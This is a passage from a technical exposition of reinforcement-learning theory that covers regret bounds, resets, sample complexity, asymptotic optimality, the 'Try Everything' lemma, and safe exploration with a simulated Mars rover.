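The theorem as proved gives a weaker guarantee still, because its bound includes a factor of 34 and a logarithm. With these included and δ = 0.05, even the robot in the first row needs about ten billion steps before the bound falls below T.

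Jaksch and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. For any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D that is large enough relative to S and A, and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D on which the algorithm's expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015√(DSAT). The MDP is built from copies of a two-state piece, in which one state gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. The agent moves between the two states with probability 4/D per step whatever it does, except that in one copy a single action makes the move to the rewarding state slightly more likely. When D is large, moves are rare, so the agent takes a long time to learn which action is better.

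The upper and lower bounds agree in T and A but differ by a factor of √(DS), which is about 20 for the robot. Later algorithms reduced the upper bound to √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors, so the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the diameter.

### When the diameter is infinite

UCRL2 does badly in environments where its bound is infinite, for more than one reason, although an infinite bound alone does not prove that an algorithm will do badly.

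One cause, harmless in itself, is a state that the designer lists but the agent can never reach. UCRL2 has no data about this state, so it assumes that the state gives the maximum reward and that every action has a tiny chance of leading there. Over an endless run, even a tiny chance makes the state look worth pursuing, so the agent keeps trying to reach it and never settles on the best policy.

The robot without a rescue has a more serious problem. Suppose the robot is given only the range of rewards, 0 to 10, so a reward higher than Field's 1 may exist. At step 1,000, with δ = 0.05, the confidence region for an action that has never yielded a reward includes the maximum reward until the robot has tried the action 45 times. UCRL2 keeps testing such actions before it commits to staying at Field, and one of them is the walk from Ledge back to Field. The robot has less than a 1 percent chance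 of surviving that walk 45 times.

### Weaker assumptions

REGAL, the algorithm of Bartlett and Tewari, extends the guarantee to weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent is bound to leave for good. It replaces the diameter with the span of the optimal bias. The bias of a state is the advantage in total reward from starting there and acting optimally, and the span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias. For the rescued robot the span is 101, the difference between Field and Pit. If Pit gave a reward of 0.99 per step while the robot waited, the span would be only 2, because it measures the reward lost through a wrong turn. The diameter would still be 102, because it measures only how long the return takes.

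REGAL is optimistic with a penalty. In place of the plausible MDP M with the highest average reward λ\*(M), it chooses the one that maximizes

λ\*(M) − C × span(M).

This makes it less likely to assume that a distant state is far better than everything else. Bartlett and Tewari prove a regret bound of order span × S√(AT), but the right value of C depends on how often the agent will visit each state-action pair in the coming round, which it can't know. Another version doesn't need this information, but it needs an upper limit H on the span, and its regret is of order HS√(AT). The designer therefore has to know in advance roughly how much reward the agent could lose through the worst recoverable mistake.

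A third version was meant to work without H, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric later found what they call a major flaw in its proof. There is also a gap in the proof of Bartlett and Tewari's lower bound, which would have shown that regret must grow at least in proportion to the one-way diameter. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recommends treating that bound as a conjecture, because the standard technique yields only the square root of the diameter.

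Bartlett and Tewari say that no regret guarantee can cover all MDPs outside the weakly communicating class unless the criterion changes, because the agent might start in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards.

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), handle unreachable states without requiring H. They argue that such states are common because designers often define states by combining variables. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a state is a position and a velocity, so the state space includes a car at the left edge of the track moving quickly to the right. The car can never reach that state, because it would have to pick up speed further left, where there is no track.

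Their algorithm, TUCRL, follows UCRL2 but limits when unvisited states count as reachable. At step t, it allows for an action leading to an unvisited state only if the agent has tried that action at most about √(t/SA) times. With the robot's eight state-action pairs, the limit is 100 tries at step 80,000. Beyond the limit, TUCRL treats the action as never leading anywhere new. Because the limit rises with t, TUCRL can later allow for that possibility again. Its regret is of order √T and depends on the diameter of only the part of the MDP in which the agent can move around.

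In a simulated taxi problem with 500 states, 100 of them unreachable, UCRL's regret grew in proportion to time while TUCRL learned the task. With the unreachable states removed, the two did about equally well.

TUCRL still requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. TUCRL can therefore handle a room that the agent cannot enter, but not one that the agent can enter and then cannot leave. The example of the robot without a rescue violates this condition if Pit is reachable from Home.

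Fruit and colleagues also prove that not knowing which states are reachable does lasting harm to an agent's performance. In their example, an agent in state x can take a safe action that gives a reward of ½, or a gamble that gives no reward but moves it to state y with probability ε. In y, it can get a reward of 1 per step. The best long-run policy is to keep gambling until the move succeeds if ε is positive, however small, but never to gamble if ε is zero.

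If an algorithm has regret of order ln T when ε is zero, it can gamble only about ln T times in T steps, since each gamble loses ½. But it needs about 1/ε gambles to discover a positive ε, which may take on the order of e^(1/ε) steps. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁴³ steps. No algorithm can therefore have logarithmic regret when y is unreachable and also learn within a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε whenever y is reachable. TUCRL does the latter, but its regret keeps growing like √T. This result doesn't depend on exploration being dangerous, since a failed gamble in this example only loses the agent half a unit of reward.

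### How often a good learner must go back

The bounds so far concern the worst MDP of a given size. Other bounds give the regret that is unavoidable in one particular MDP for a learner that does well in every MDP of its class. Researchers have had such bounds since the 1980s for ergodic MDPs, where the agent recovers whatever it does. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (Ortner, 2020) uses ergodicity to prove a worst-case bound of order √(t_mix SAT), where t_mix is the longest time that any policy takes to come close to its long-run pattern of visits. The algorithm evaluates each policy as a whole, using a sample path pieced together from past observations. This makes the proof short, but there are too many policies for the algorithm to be practical.

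Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, extend the lower bound for particular MDPs to the class of communicating MDPs. They consider consistent learners, whose regret in every MDP of the class eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Such a learner's regret in an MDP M is at least about K(M) ln T, where three requirements determine the constant K(M) for each M.

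The learner must keep exploring options that look worse. In Boone and Maillard's example, an agent can go round an inner circle of five states, with an average reward of 2 per step, or an outer circle, with an average reward of 1. An agent that stays on the inner circle cannot tell this MDP from another in which the outer circle's average reward is 2.1. To rule out that alternative, it has to take roughly 1.65 ln T of its first T steps on the outer circle. That number is small but grows without limit, from about 23 in the first million steps to about 34 in the first billion.

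The learner must also *co-explore*, meaning it must visit every optimal part of the environment far more often than the suboptimal parts. If some optimal policy keeps using a state-action pair, the learner's expected number of visits to that pair must grow faster than ln T. The proof assumes that the pair's reward could be slightly higher than it is. If two separate routines are equally good, the agent cannot settle on one, because in an almost identical MDP the other would be slightly better. Visits to an optimal pair add no regret in themselves, but travelling between the two routines may.

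Finally, the agent must enter each state about as often as it leaves it, so to sample a distant action it must also spend time travelling there and back. This requirement makes the communicating case much harder than the ergodic one. Boone and Maillard prove that computing the constant is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, a level of difficulty thought to be above NP, and that even checking whether a proposed pattern of visits gathers enough information is coNP-hard. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) bounds K(M) by a quantity of order SA × D³/Δ², where D is the diameter and Δ is a gap in average reward between optimal and suboptimal policies.

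The lower bound implies that if a reward above Field's is possible, a consistent learner must keep returning to Ledge, however often it has found nothing there. The robot can keep making these trips only because someone pulls it out. With that rescue, it loses about 11 units of reward per trip on average, and the trips can be rare enough for the total loss to grow only slowly.

### Resets as a hidden assumption

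A reset makes the condition on the environment unnecessary. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why early theorists wanted one. Suppose the agent's first action takes it into one of two unconnected regions, one generally rich in rewards and the other poor. The agent cannot know which action to choose, so penalizing it for the wrong one seems unfair. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter avoided the problem in 1994 by assuming that learning takes place in trials of fixed length, all from the same starting state. An agent that has chosen the poor region can choose again in the next trial.

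Resets make learning much easier. Strehl and Littman note that an agent with resets can find an arbitrarily good policy after a number of experiences that doesn't depend on the number of states, which is impossible in general without resets.

In regret bounds for episodic learning, the episode length H replaces the diameter as the limit on the reward lost to a mistake. Ortner reports that the best possible regret in this setting is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors. If someone returns the robot to Home every 100 steps, the bound divided by T is about 0.03 at a million steps, whether or not Pit has a rescue. Ortner adds that results for a single uninterrupted run carry over easily to the episodic setting, but not the other way round.

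The assumption can be hard to notice because common test problems already satisfy it. Fruit and colleagues defend TUCRL's condition on the starting state by noting that every problem with resets meets it, including Mountain Car, Atari games and the taxi. In the Atari game Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall and can't put them back, so the environment counts as communicating only if the restart is one of its transitions. A theorem proved under that condition applies to a robot only if something can return the robot to a starting state, as the restart does in the game.

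### Judging the learner only from where it is

The remaining way to assume recovery is to change the standard of comparison. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved guarantees without resets for discounted rewards, but they required only that the agent end up with a near-optimal policy from the last state it reached. According to Strehl and Littman, no learner can achieve near-optimal reward from the *first* state. The agent inevitably makes mistakes at the start, when it knows nothing, and discounting gives those steps the most weight.

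Sham Kakade turned this idea into what is now the usual definition. As Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, state it, the *sample complexity* of a learner is the number of steps t at which

V^(Aₜ)(sₜ) < V\*(sₜ) − ε.

The left side is the learner's expected discounted reward from its current state sₜ if it continues with its algorithm, and V\*(sₜ) is the highest that any policy could achieve from the same state. A step therefore counts as a mistake only if the learner's expected reward is more than ε below the best still achievable from its current state.

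The best-known algorithm with a guarantee of this kind is R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, introduced with a guarantee about average reward. It begins by assuming that every action in every state pays the maximum, and replaces that assumption with estimates as data come in. Strehl and colleagues give it a sample complexity of order

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

ignoring logarithms. For the robot, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 32 trillion steps, so the bound has no practical value as a number. What makes it remarkable is that it holds with high probability in every finite MDP, and the diameter does not appear in it. Strehl and colleagues count this as an advantage over regret bounds, because a designer rarely knows the diameter. But it also means that the guarantee is just as good for the robot without a rescue as for the robot with one.

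For example, take γ = 0.99 and suppose that the robot without a rescue walks from Field to Ledge, then tries to return to Field and stay there. The best value in Field is 100 and the value of this plan is 89.2, so the step to Ledge counts as a mistake if ε is below 10.8. Trying to return is not a mistake, even if the robot falls, because it achieves the best value available on Ledge, 89.1. The robot makes no further mistakes in Pit, where every policy earns zero. It has permanently lost everything it could have earned, but this adds only one step to its sample complexity.

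Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't limit when the learner acts badly or how badly it acts at those steps. That is reasonable if all mistakes are about equally bad, but a trap makes one mistake worse than all the others combined. Jaksch and colleagues noticed a related difference between their own kind of regret and regret judged from the states the learner visits. With γ = 0, a policy that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret of the second kind, even if it never moves to the states where the good rewards are.

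The test can also rate the wrong robot higher. Suppose a second robot has reached Ledge and stays there because it is unsure of the path. It gets nothing, but it could expect 89.1 by trying to return, so the test counts every step it waits as a mistake, while it counts none for the robot in Pit.

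## What can a learner guarantee when some mistakes are permanent?

Each guarantee discussed so far depends on the agent being able to return to states it has left, on someone resetting it, or on a comparison that leaves out what it has already lost. Without at least one of these conditions, no learner can guarantee low regret in every environment. This can be proved with only two environments and one choice.

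### Two environments that are mirror images

In the One-way door, action a keeps a reward of 1 per step and action b leads to a reward of 0 forever. Kosoy pairs this environment with a mirror image in which the two actions swap roles. The learner knows it is in one of these environments, but not which.

Suppose the learner starts with b with probability p. It has not yet seen anything that distinguishes the environments, so p is the same in both. Over T steps it loses about pT on average in the first environment and about (1 − p)T in the second. These losses add up to about T, so the larger is at least about T/2. A learner that flips a fair coin achieves this minimum, while one that always starts with the same action loses about T in one of the environments.

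More computing power would not help, because the only informative observation comes after the choice. A safe way to postpone the choice would not help either. Suppose a third action yields reward r per step and reveals nothing. Postponing forever then loses (1 − r)T, and adding the two losses as before shows that the larger is at least about T/2 or (1 − r)T, whichever is smaller. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T unless postponing yields as much reward as the best action.

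Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains an earlier version of the example, in which the first action alone decides whether the agent goes to "heaven", with a reward of 1 ever after, or to "hell", with 0. An agent is *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best achievable average in every one of them. The example shows that no agent can be self-optimizing for a class that contains both this environment and the one with the two actions swapped. This rules out a natural hope for Hutter's agent, which is meant for every computable environment.

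Plaut and colleagues sort the literature by approach to this problem. Researchers either assume all errors are recoverable, give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid the fatal ones, or let it ask for help.

### Classes that an agent can learn

Hutter also proved a positive result in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Suppose the agent's prior gives each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), and the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward under that prior. This policy is self-optimizing for the class if any policy is.

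The core of the proof is one line. Let L(ν) be what the Bayes-optimal policy loses in environment ν by comparison with the best policy for ν, and let L′(ν) be the loss of some other policy. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted total loss, so for the true environment μ,

w(μ) L(μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) L(ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) L′(ν).

If the other policy's loss per step tends to zero in every environment, the right-hand side divided by the number of steps does too, and so does L(μ) per step.

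Hutter, who uses "ergodic" in the looser sense, shows that some policy is self-optimizing for the class of communicating MDPs. An agent that will act for m steps can choose actions at random for about m^(2/3) of them (10,000 out of a million), estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the best plan for its estimates. Its average loss is of order m^(−1/3).

The random phase makes this unsuitable for the robot that has no rescue. If that robot starts from Field and chooses uniformly at random among its actions, it falls into Pit after 70 steps on average.

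### Doing as well as possible from here

One can instead keep the large class of environments and weaken the goal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, do this for environments that need not be Markov, so the agent's situation at time t is its whole history hₜ. Let V^π(hₜ) be the discounted reward that policy π can expect from there on, scaled so that the maximum is 1, and let V\*(hₜ) be the best that any policy could expect. An agent is

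- *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class;
- *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over the first n steps tends to zero.

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they affect shrinks to zero.

Both definitions start the comparison from the learner's own history, as sample complexity does. So in the mirror-image environments, a learner that chooses its first action by coin flip, and repeats that action if it turned out well, is *strongly* asymptotically optimal. By its second step it either knows the right action or is in a state where every action is equally useless. Its expected regret is still about T/2. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem but say it seems unavoidable in non-ergodic environments.

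The criterion is hard to meet when the class contains every computable environment, even though it looks weak. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal there under any computable discounting. In their example, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must at some point stop choosing "down" for long stretches. A second environment looks the same, except that from that point on, a sufficiently long stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never chooses "down" for that long, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and keeps getting ½ when it could have had nearly twice as much.

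Random exploration avoids this problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a slightly relaxed guarantee, in which the gap from optimal performance eventually stays below a chosen ε. Its agent predicts its own future rewards without modelling the environment, and it keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate forever.

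### What recoverability adds

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, identify what an agent needs to get from this kind of optimality to low regret. An environment is *recoverable* if

sup over π of | E^(π\*)[V\*(hₜ)] − E^π[V\*(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where E^π averages over the histories that policy π produces and π\* is the optimal policy. In words, one agent follows the worst possible policy until time t and another follows the optimal policy from the start. If both act optimally from then on, the difference between their prospects must vanish as t grows. In the first of the mirror-image environments the difference is always 1, because the worst policy has taken b.

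They prove that in a recoverable environment, if an agent's expected gap V\* − V^π tends to zero, its regret against the best policy from the *start* grows more slowly than T. The theorem gives no rate, unlike the finite-time bounds for communicating MDPs, but it also covers environments that are not MDPs.

The theorem also requires the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead rewards still matter under its discounting, to grow more slowly than t. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life so far on exploration. But if the horizon doesn't grow, as with ordinary discounting, the environment may not be recoverable in this sense. The rescued robot's environment isn't recoverable at γ = 0.99, because a fall reduces the robot's value by about half no matter how late it happens.

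Leike and colleagues suggest the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, which make the horizon grow roughly in proportion to √t. At step one million, the robot then looks about 2,000 steps ahead, and a fall reduces its value by about 5 percent. At step 100 million, a fall reduces its value by about half a percent. With a growing horizon, every weakly communicating finite MDP is recoverable, even if the agent observes the state only partially.

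Leike and colleagues and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both note that, outside recoverable environments, even an agent that knows the environment fully can fail to achieve low regret. Suppose an agent can either earn ½ per step forever or take 1 once and get nothing afterwards. If the discount factor γ is below ½, the optimal discounted policy takes the 1, and its undiscounted regret then grows by ½ per step. A learner that copied this policy perfectly would have the same regret.

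### Why an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything

Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even forces it to search every trap for hidden reward. Cohen and colleagues formalized this warning as a theorem about an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, with an added condition on the environment it is actually in.

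That condition is the *No Heaven* assumption, which requires that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum. An agent that received nearly maximal rewards forever could stop exploring without giving anything up. The assumption allows maximal rewards infinitely often, as long as they don't fill the agent's horizon. Whether the robot's world satisfies it depends on the range of possible rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the robot can violate the assumption by staying in Field, where it receives the maximum reward forever. If they range from 0 to 10, a robot in Field gets only a tenth of the maximum.

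In the second case, where there is no rescue, suppose that a strongly optimal robot sets out from Field to Ledge and back exactly 50 times in total. A mimic environment could behave exactly like the real one until the 51st such trip, after which every reward is 10 forever. A short program could compute this environment from a program for the real one, so it belongs to the class. The robot never makes the 51st trip, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the mimic it collects a tenth of the maximum, although something close to the maximum is always two moves away. So it is not strongly optimal there, which contradicts the supposition.

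The argument does not depend on the number 50 or on the trip. Cohen and colleagues call the general result the "Try Everything" lemma. For any computable way of acting, any number of steps m, and any recognizable situation that occurs infinitely often, the agent will, with probability 1, act in that way for m steps from that situation infinitely often. The proof is by induction on m. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often but the whole sequence only finitely often, it stops one step short of the mimic's heaven infinitely often.

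The agent is then destroyed, as the shuttling robot was. Suppose a recognizable situation keeps occurring in which some way of acting would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent must try that way of acting again and again, and its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

The theorem covers any event, of which destruction is only the most striking example. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, meaning that the opportunities just described stop occurring. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, where "regularly" means from situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time.

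Cohen and colleagues stress that asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, yet it leads an agent to the same outcome.

### What "incapacitated" means, and how strong the assumptions are

Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, so losing them implies a great loss of ability. By comparison, they note, mental hospitals recognize that even a pen can give a patient that capacity. They accept that the word would not suit a chess program.

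The formal definition of "incapacitated" is broader than the ordinary meaning. If someone fills in Pit while the robot is at Home, the robot counts as incapacitated because it can no longer destroy itself, though it can work as well as before. Destruction can also count as inaccessible when the danger fades. If an agent's nth attempt kills it with probability 1/n², counting from n = 2, no fixed ε > 0 is a lower bound on the risk of every attempt, and the agent has an even chance of surviving them all. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's own caution will not save it while a lasting danger remains within reach, but not that every such agent ends up dead or crippled.

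The proof depends most on the assumption that the agent must become optimal in *every* computable environment, including bizarre ones that reward the 51st walk along a ledge after punishing the first 50. If the class contains only the two mirror-image environments, a strongly optimal agent that happens to start with the right action can keep taking it forever and never try the other. Cohen and colleagues defend the large class by arguing that advanced agents will act in a world that is not a small, fully observed MDP. But the proof does not apply if a designer can exclude the mimics in advance.

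The No Heaven assumption matters less in practice, because the best-known agents with these guarantees, including Inq, explore in a way that satisfies the "Try Everything" lemma whether or not the assumption holds. The theorem also doesn't establish when an agent will make the attempt that destroys it, and the agent might survive for a very long time first.

### An agent that stops exploring

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. A Bayes-optimal agent can reach the same decision by calculation.

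The standard example of such an agent is Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent. Its prior covers all computable environments and favours those with short programs, but the prior is uncomputable, so AIXI can't be run. Lattimore and Hutter report Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI eventually stops exploring and so is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues show how this can happen in a smaller case.

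The agent has two actions and discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9 per step. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i, and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns probability ½ to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probability that action 1 gives a reward from the beginning is therefore ¼.

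An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. One that tries it at step 0, keeps to it if it pays and otherwise returns to action 0 for good, has a value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

The factor 0.9 × 0.5 is the value of earning nothing now and ½ per step afterwards. An early trial is clearly worthwhile.

Now suppose that the agent has just tried action 1 at step 100 and got nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1/103. Even if it were certain to pay at the next trial whenever it pays at all, that trial would be worth at most

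(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent's belief doesn't change while it takes action 0, so waiting never makes another trial attractive. It has stopped exploring for good.

Step 100 is later than necessary. After a failure at step t, the probability that action 1 ever yields a reward is 1/(t + 3). Another trial can raise the value only if this probability exceeds 1/11, so no further trial is worthwhile after a failure at step 8 or later.

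In this example, a failed trial loses the agent only ½ unit of reward. If a failed trial destroyed the agent, leaving a reward of 0 for ever, the agent would never try action 1. The probability that action 1 has started to yield reward by step t is always below ½, so a trial is always worth less than the ½ the agent can have for certain. Never trying action 1 saves the agent if the action never yields reward, but if it yields reward from step 200, the agent forgoes ½ per step from then on.

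### The price is dependence on the prior

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but AIXI need not be best in any particular one. In the mirror-image environments, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the action its prior favours. It then gets perfect results in one environment and loses everything in the other, so its safety depends entirely on whether the prior was right.

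More data doesn't always correct a bad prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior around any computable policy π. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π, but sends the agent to hell, where the reward is always 0, as soon as it deviates. As long as the agent follows π, its observations provide no evidence against this environment, so the environment's weight never falls.

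For a threshold of 0.05, the weight on the threat stays at about 95 percent. The agent can then expect at most about 0.048 from deviating, even if it would receive the maximum reward in every other case. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so, even if another policy would earn far more. Universal priors of this kind exist for every computable π, including policies that lead into traps. The agent's caution depends on its prior, so it may avoid safe actions and take dangerous ones.

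Sunehag and Hutter (2012) note in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can fail to become optimal even when it considers only finitely many deterministic environments and gives each a positive probability. Their remedy is optimism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Both remedies make the agent test possibilities it would otherwise have left alone. In the class of all computable environments, Thompson sampling again requires the agent to try everything.

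*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) takes the opposite approach and deliberately uses the fear of hell. The agent's prior allows for a reward far below any the real environment gives. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from anything unprecedented and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. In the mimic environments, one more try can lead to heaven, whereas this agent has reason to avoid even the first. It does not initiate exploration itself, so a trusted mentor has to do it.

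## How can an agent explore while keeping a way back?

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed letting an agent explore anywhere as long as it can probably still get back. This is a middle course between trying everything and avoiding everything unfamiliar. They compare the agent to a skier who avoids valleys that have no lift back up.

### Safety as the chance of getting home

Formally, an exploration policy that starts from a home state s₀ and ends at a random recall time T is δ-safe if some return policy then satisfies

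E_β[ P(the agent gets back to s₀ after recall) ] ≥ δ.

Here E_β is the average over the agent's belief β about which MDP it is in. The designer chooses the safety level δ. In the basic version, recall has the same probability, 1 − γ, at every step. For a robot helicopter, recall might mean running low on fuel, and getting home might mean landing undamaged.

In a communicating environment that the agent knows, every policy is δ-safe for every δ. This is true even if the robot's rescue from Pit takes a million steps on average, because the definition sets no deadline. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires the agent to return within a fixed number of steps.

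They also consider three simpler definitions and give a counterexample to each.

The risk can depend on how often a policy uses an action, which is a problem for the most obvious alternative, labeling states or actions as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones. For example, suppose the robot without a rescue has Field as its home state and a 1 percent chance of recall at each step. If it walks to Ledge once, comes back and stays in Field, its chance of getting home after recall is 0.90. If it keeps shuttling between the two, the chance is 0.16, because it has usually fallen before recall comes. Both policies use the same walk back from Ledge, so that action can't be labeled safe or unsafe on its own.

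One could instead require only that a way home exists in every MDP the agent considers possible. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the agent has no idea which is which. A way home exists in both possible MDPs, but no policy finds it more than half the time. If the wrong exit led back into the valley instead, a single policy that tried both exits would always get the agent home.

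The remaining shortcut is to replace the robot's belief with a single average model. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Pit has no rescue and that it has a rescue with probability 0.01 per step. In the average model, a rescue comes with probability 0.005 per step, so the robot always gets out eventually. Under its actual belief, there is an even chance that it never gets out. The average model is wrong because whether Pit has a rescue is fixed but unknown, and averaging treats it as random at every step.

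### Why the exact condition is hard to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking δ-safety is NP-hard in general. Their proof, like the one for the unichain condition, translates 3-satisfiability into an MDP. The agent steps from its home state D to a state S and waits there. To get back to D, it has to pass through one state for each clause, chosen from three that correspond to the clause's terms. It can leave a state only if the matching term is true. The agent doesn't know the truth values and considers every assignment equally likely.

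A route home has a nonzero chance of working exactly when some assignment makes every term on it true, and such a route exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Any method that always correctly determines whether the agent has a nonzero chance of returning would therefore solve 3-satisfiability.

With 20 variables, that chance may be as low as one in a million, so this policy would fail any practical safety level whether or not the formula has a solution. The proof therefore shows that the problem is hard when δ can be arbitrarily small, but not that it is hard at a fixed level such as 0.9.

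### A version that the agent can compute

To get around this, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact chance of returning with a lower bound that is easy to compute. Every policy that passes the new test is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies fail it.

The bound uses the average model after all, with a penalty each time the agent relies on an uncertain transition. The penalty for action a in state s is

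σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a)) ],

where P̄ is the average transition probability under the belief. It is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the true chance of getting home is at least the chance in the average model plus the expected sum of the penalties along the way.

For example, suppose that a climb back home either always works, with probability 0.8, or never does. In the average model, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, so its chance of getting home is 1. The penalty is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt, and the agent makes 1.25 attempts on average, which lowers the estimate to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, compared with a true chance of 0.8. The corrected estimate is cautious, but it overstates the chance of failure by a factor of two, as Moldovan and Abbeel also found in a small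 grid world. An agent that requires a chance of return of at least δ = 0.7 would turn down this trip, although the trip meets that requirement.

The agent then solves two problems in order.

1. *Return.* For every state s, it finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance v(s) of getting home. This is an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for arriving home and the penalties σ along the way.
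2. *Exploration.* It finds the policy that maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for visiting little-known places, as in R-MAX, subject to

E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(sₜ) + γ σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ.

The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the agent is recalled at step t, so the constraint weights each state's chance of return by how likely the agent is to be there when it is recalled. Standard linear programming solves both problems.

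After every step, the agent updates its belief and plans again, with its *current* state as its new home. This weakens the guarantee considerably, because δ then limits the risk of each plan but not of the whole run. At δ = 0.98, each step can carry a risk of nearly 2 percent that the agent loses its way back. After 100 such steps, the chance that it has never lost its way back is about 13 percent. If the agent slides into a crater it can't leave, the bottom of the crater becomes its home, and the constraint is then easy to satisfy. Like sample complexity, the constraint doesn't account for what the agent has already lost.

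### A simulated rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a height map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into squares 20 metres wide. A Mars rover has to make such decisions itself because a signal from Earth takes about 16 minutes to reach it. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of only 5 degrees, so many descents were one-way. It started with rough heights from satellite data and could measure nearby ground much more precisely.

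They measured exploration by the reduction in entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about the heights that the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover with δ = 0.98 learned more than twice as much, and one with δ = 0.70 learned about eleven times as much. A rover with δ = 0.98 that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one. A safety level of δ = 1 was impossible on this terrain.

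The restriction helped the rover explore because it kept the rest of the map accessible. Without it, the rover heads for whatever it can learn most from next, even if it can learn nothing more afterwards. The efficiency guarantees of ordinary exploration methods don't apply here, because with craters the environment is no longer communicating. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same effect in randomly generated grid worlds, running between 20 and 1,000 experiments for each grid size.

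The benefit depends on where the unexplored territory lies. In these tests, most of it lay outside the craters. If most of it lay beyond a one-way descent, the constraint would keep the rover away from it. Even on Mars, the strictest setting in the table produced the smallest gain, so stricter constraints did not always improve exploration.

### SafeMDP: growing a safe region step by step

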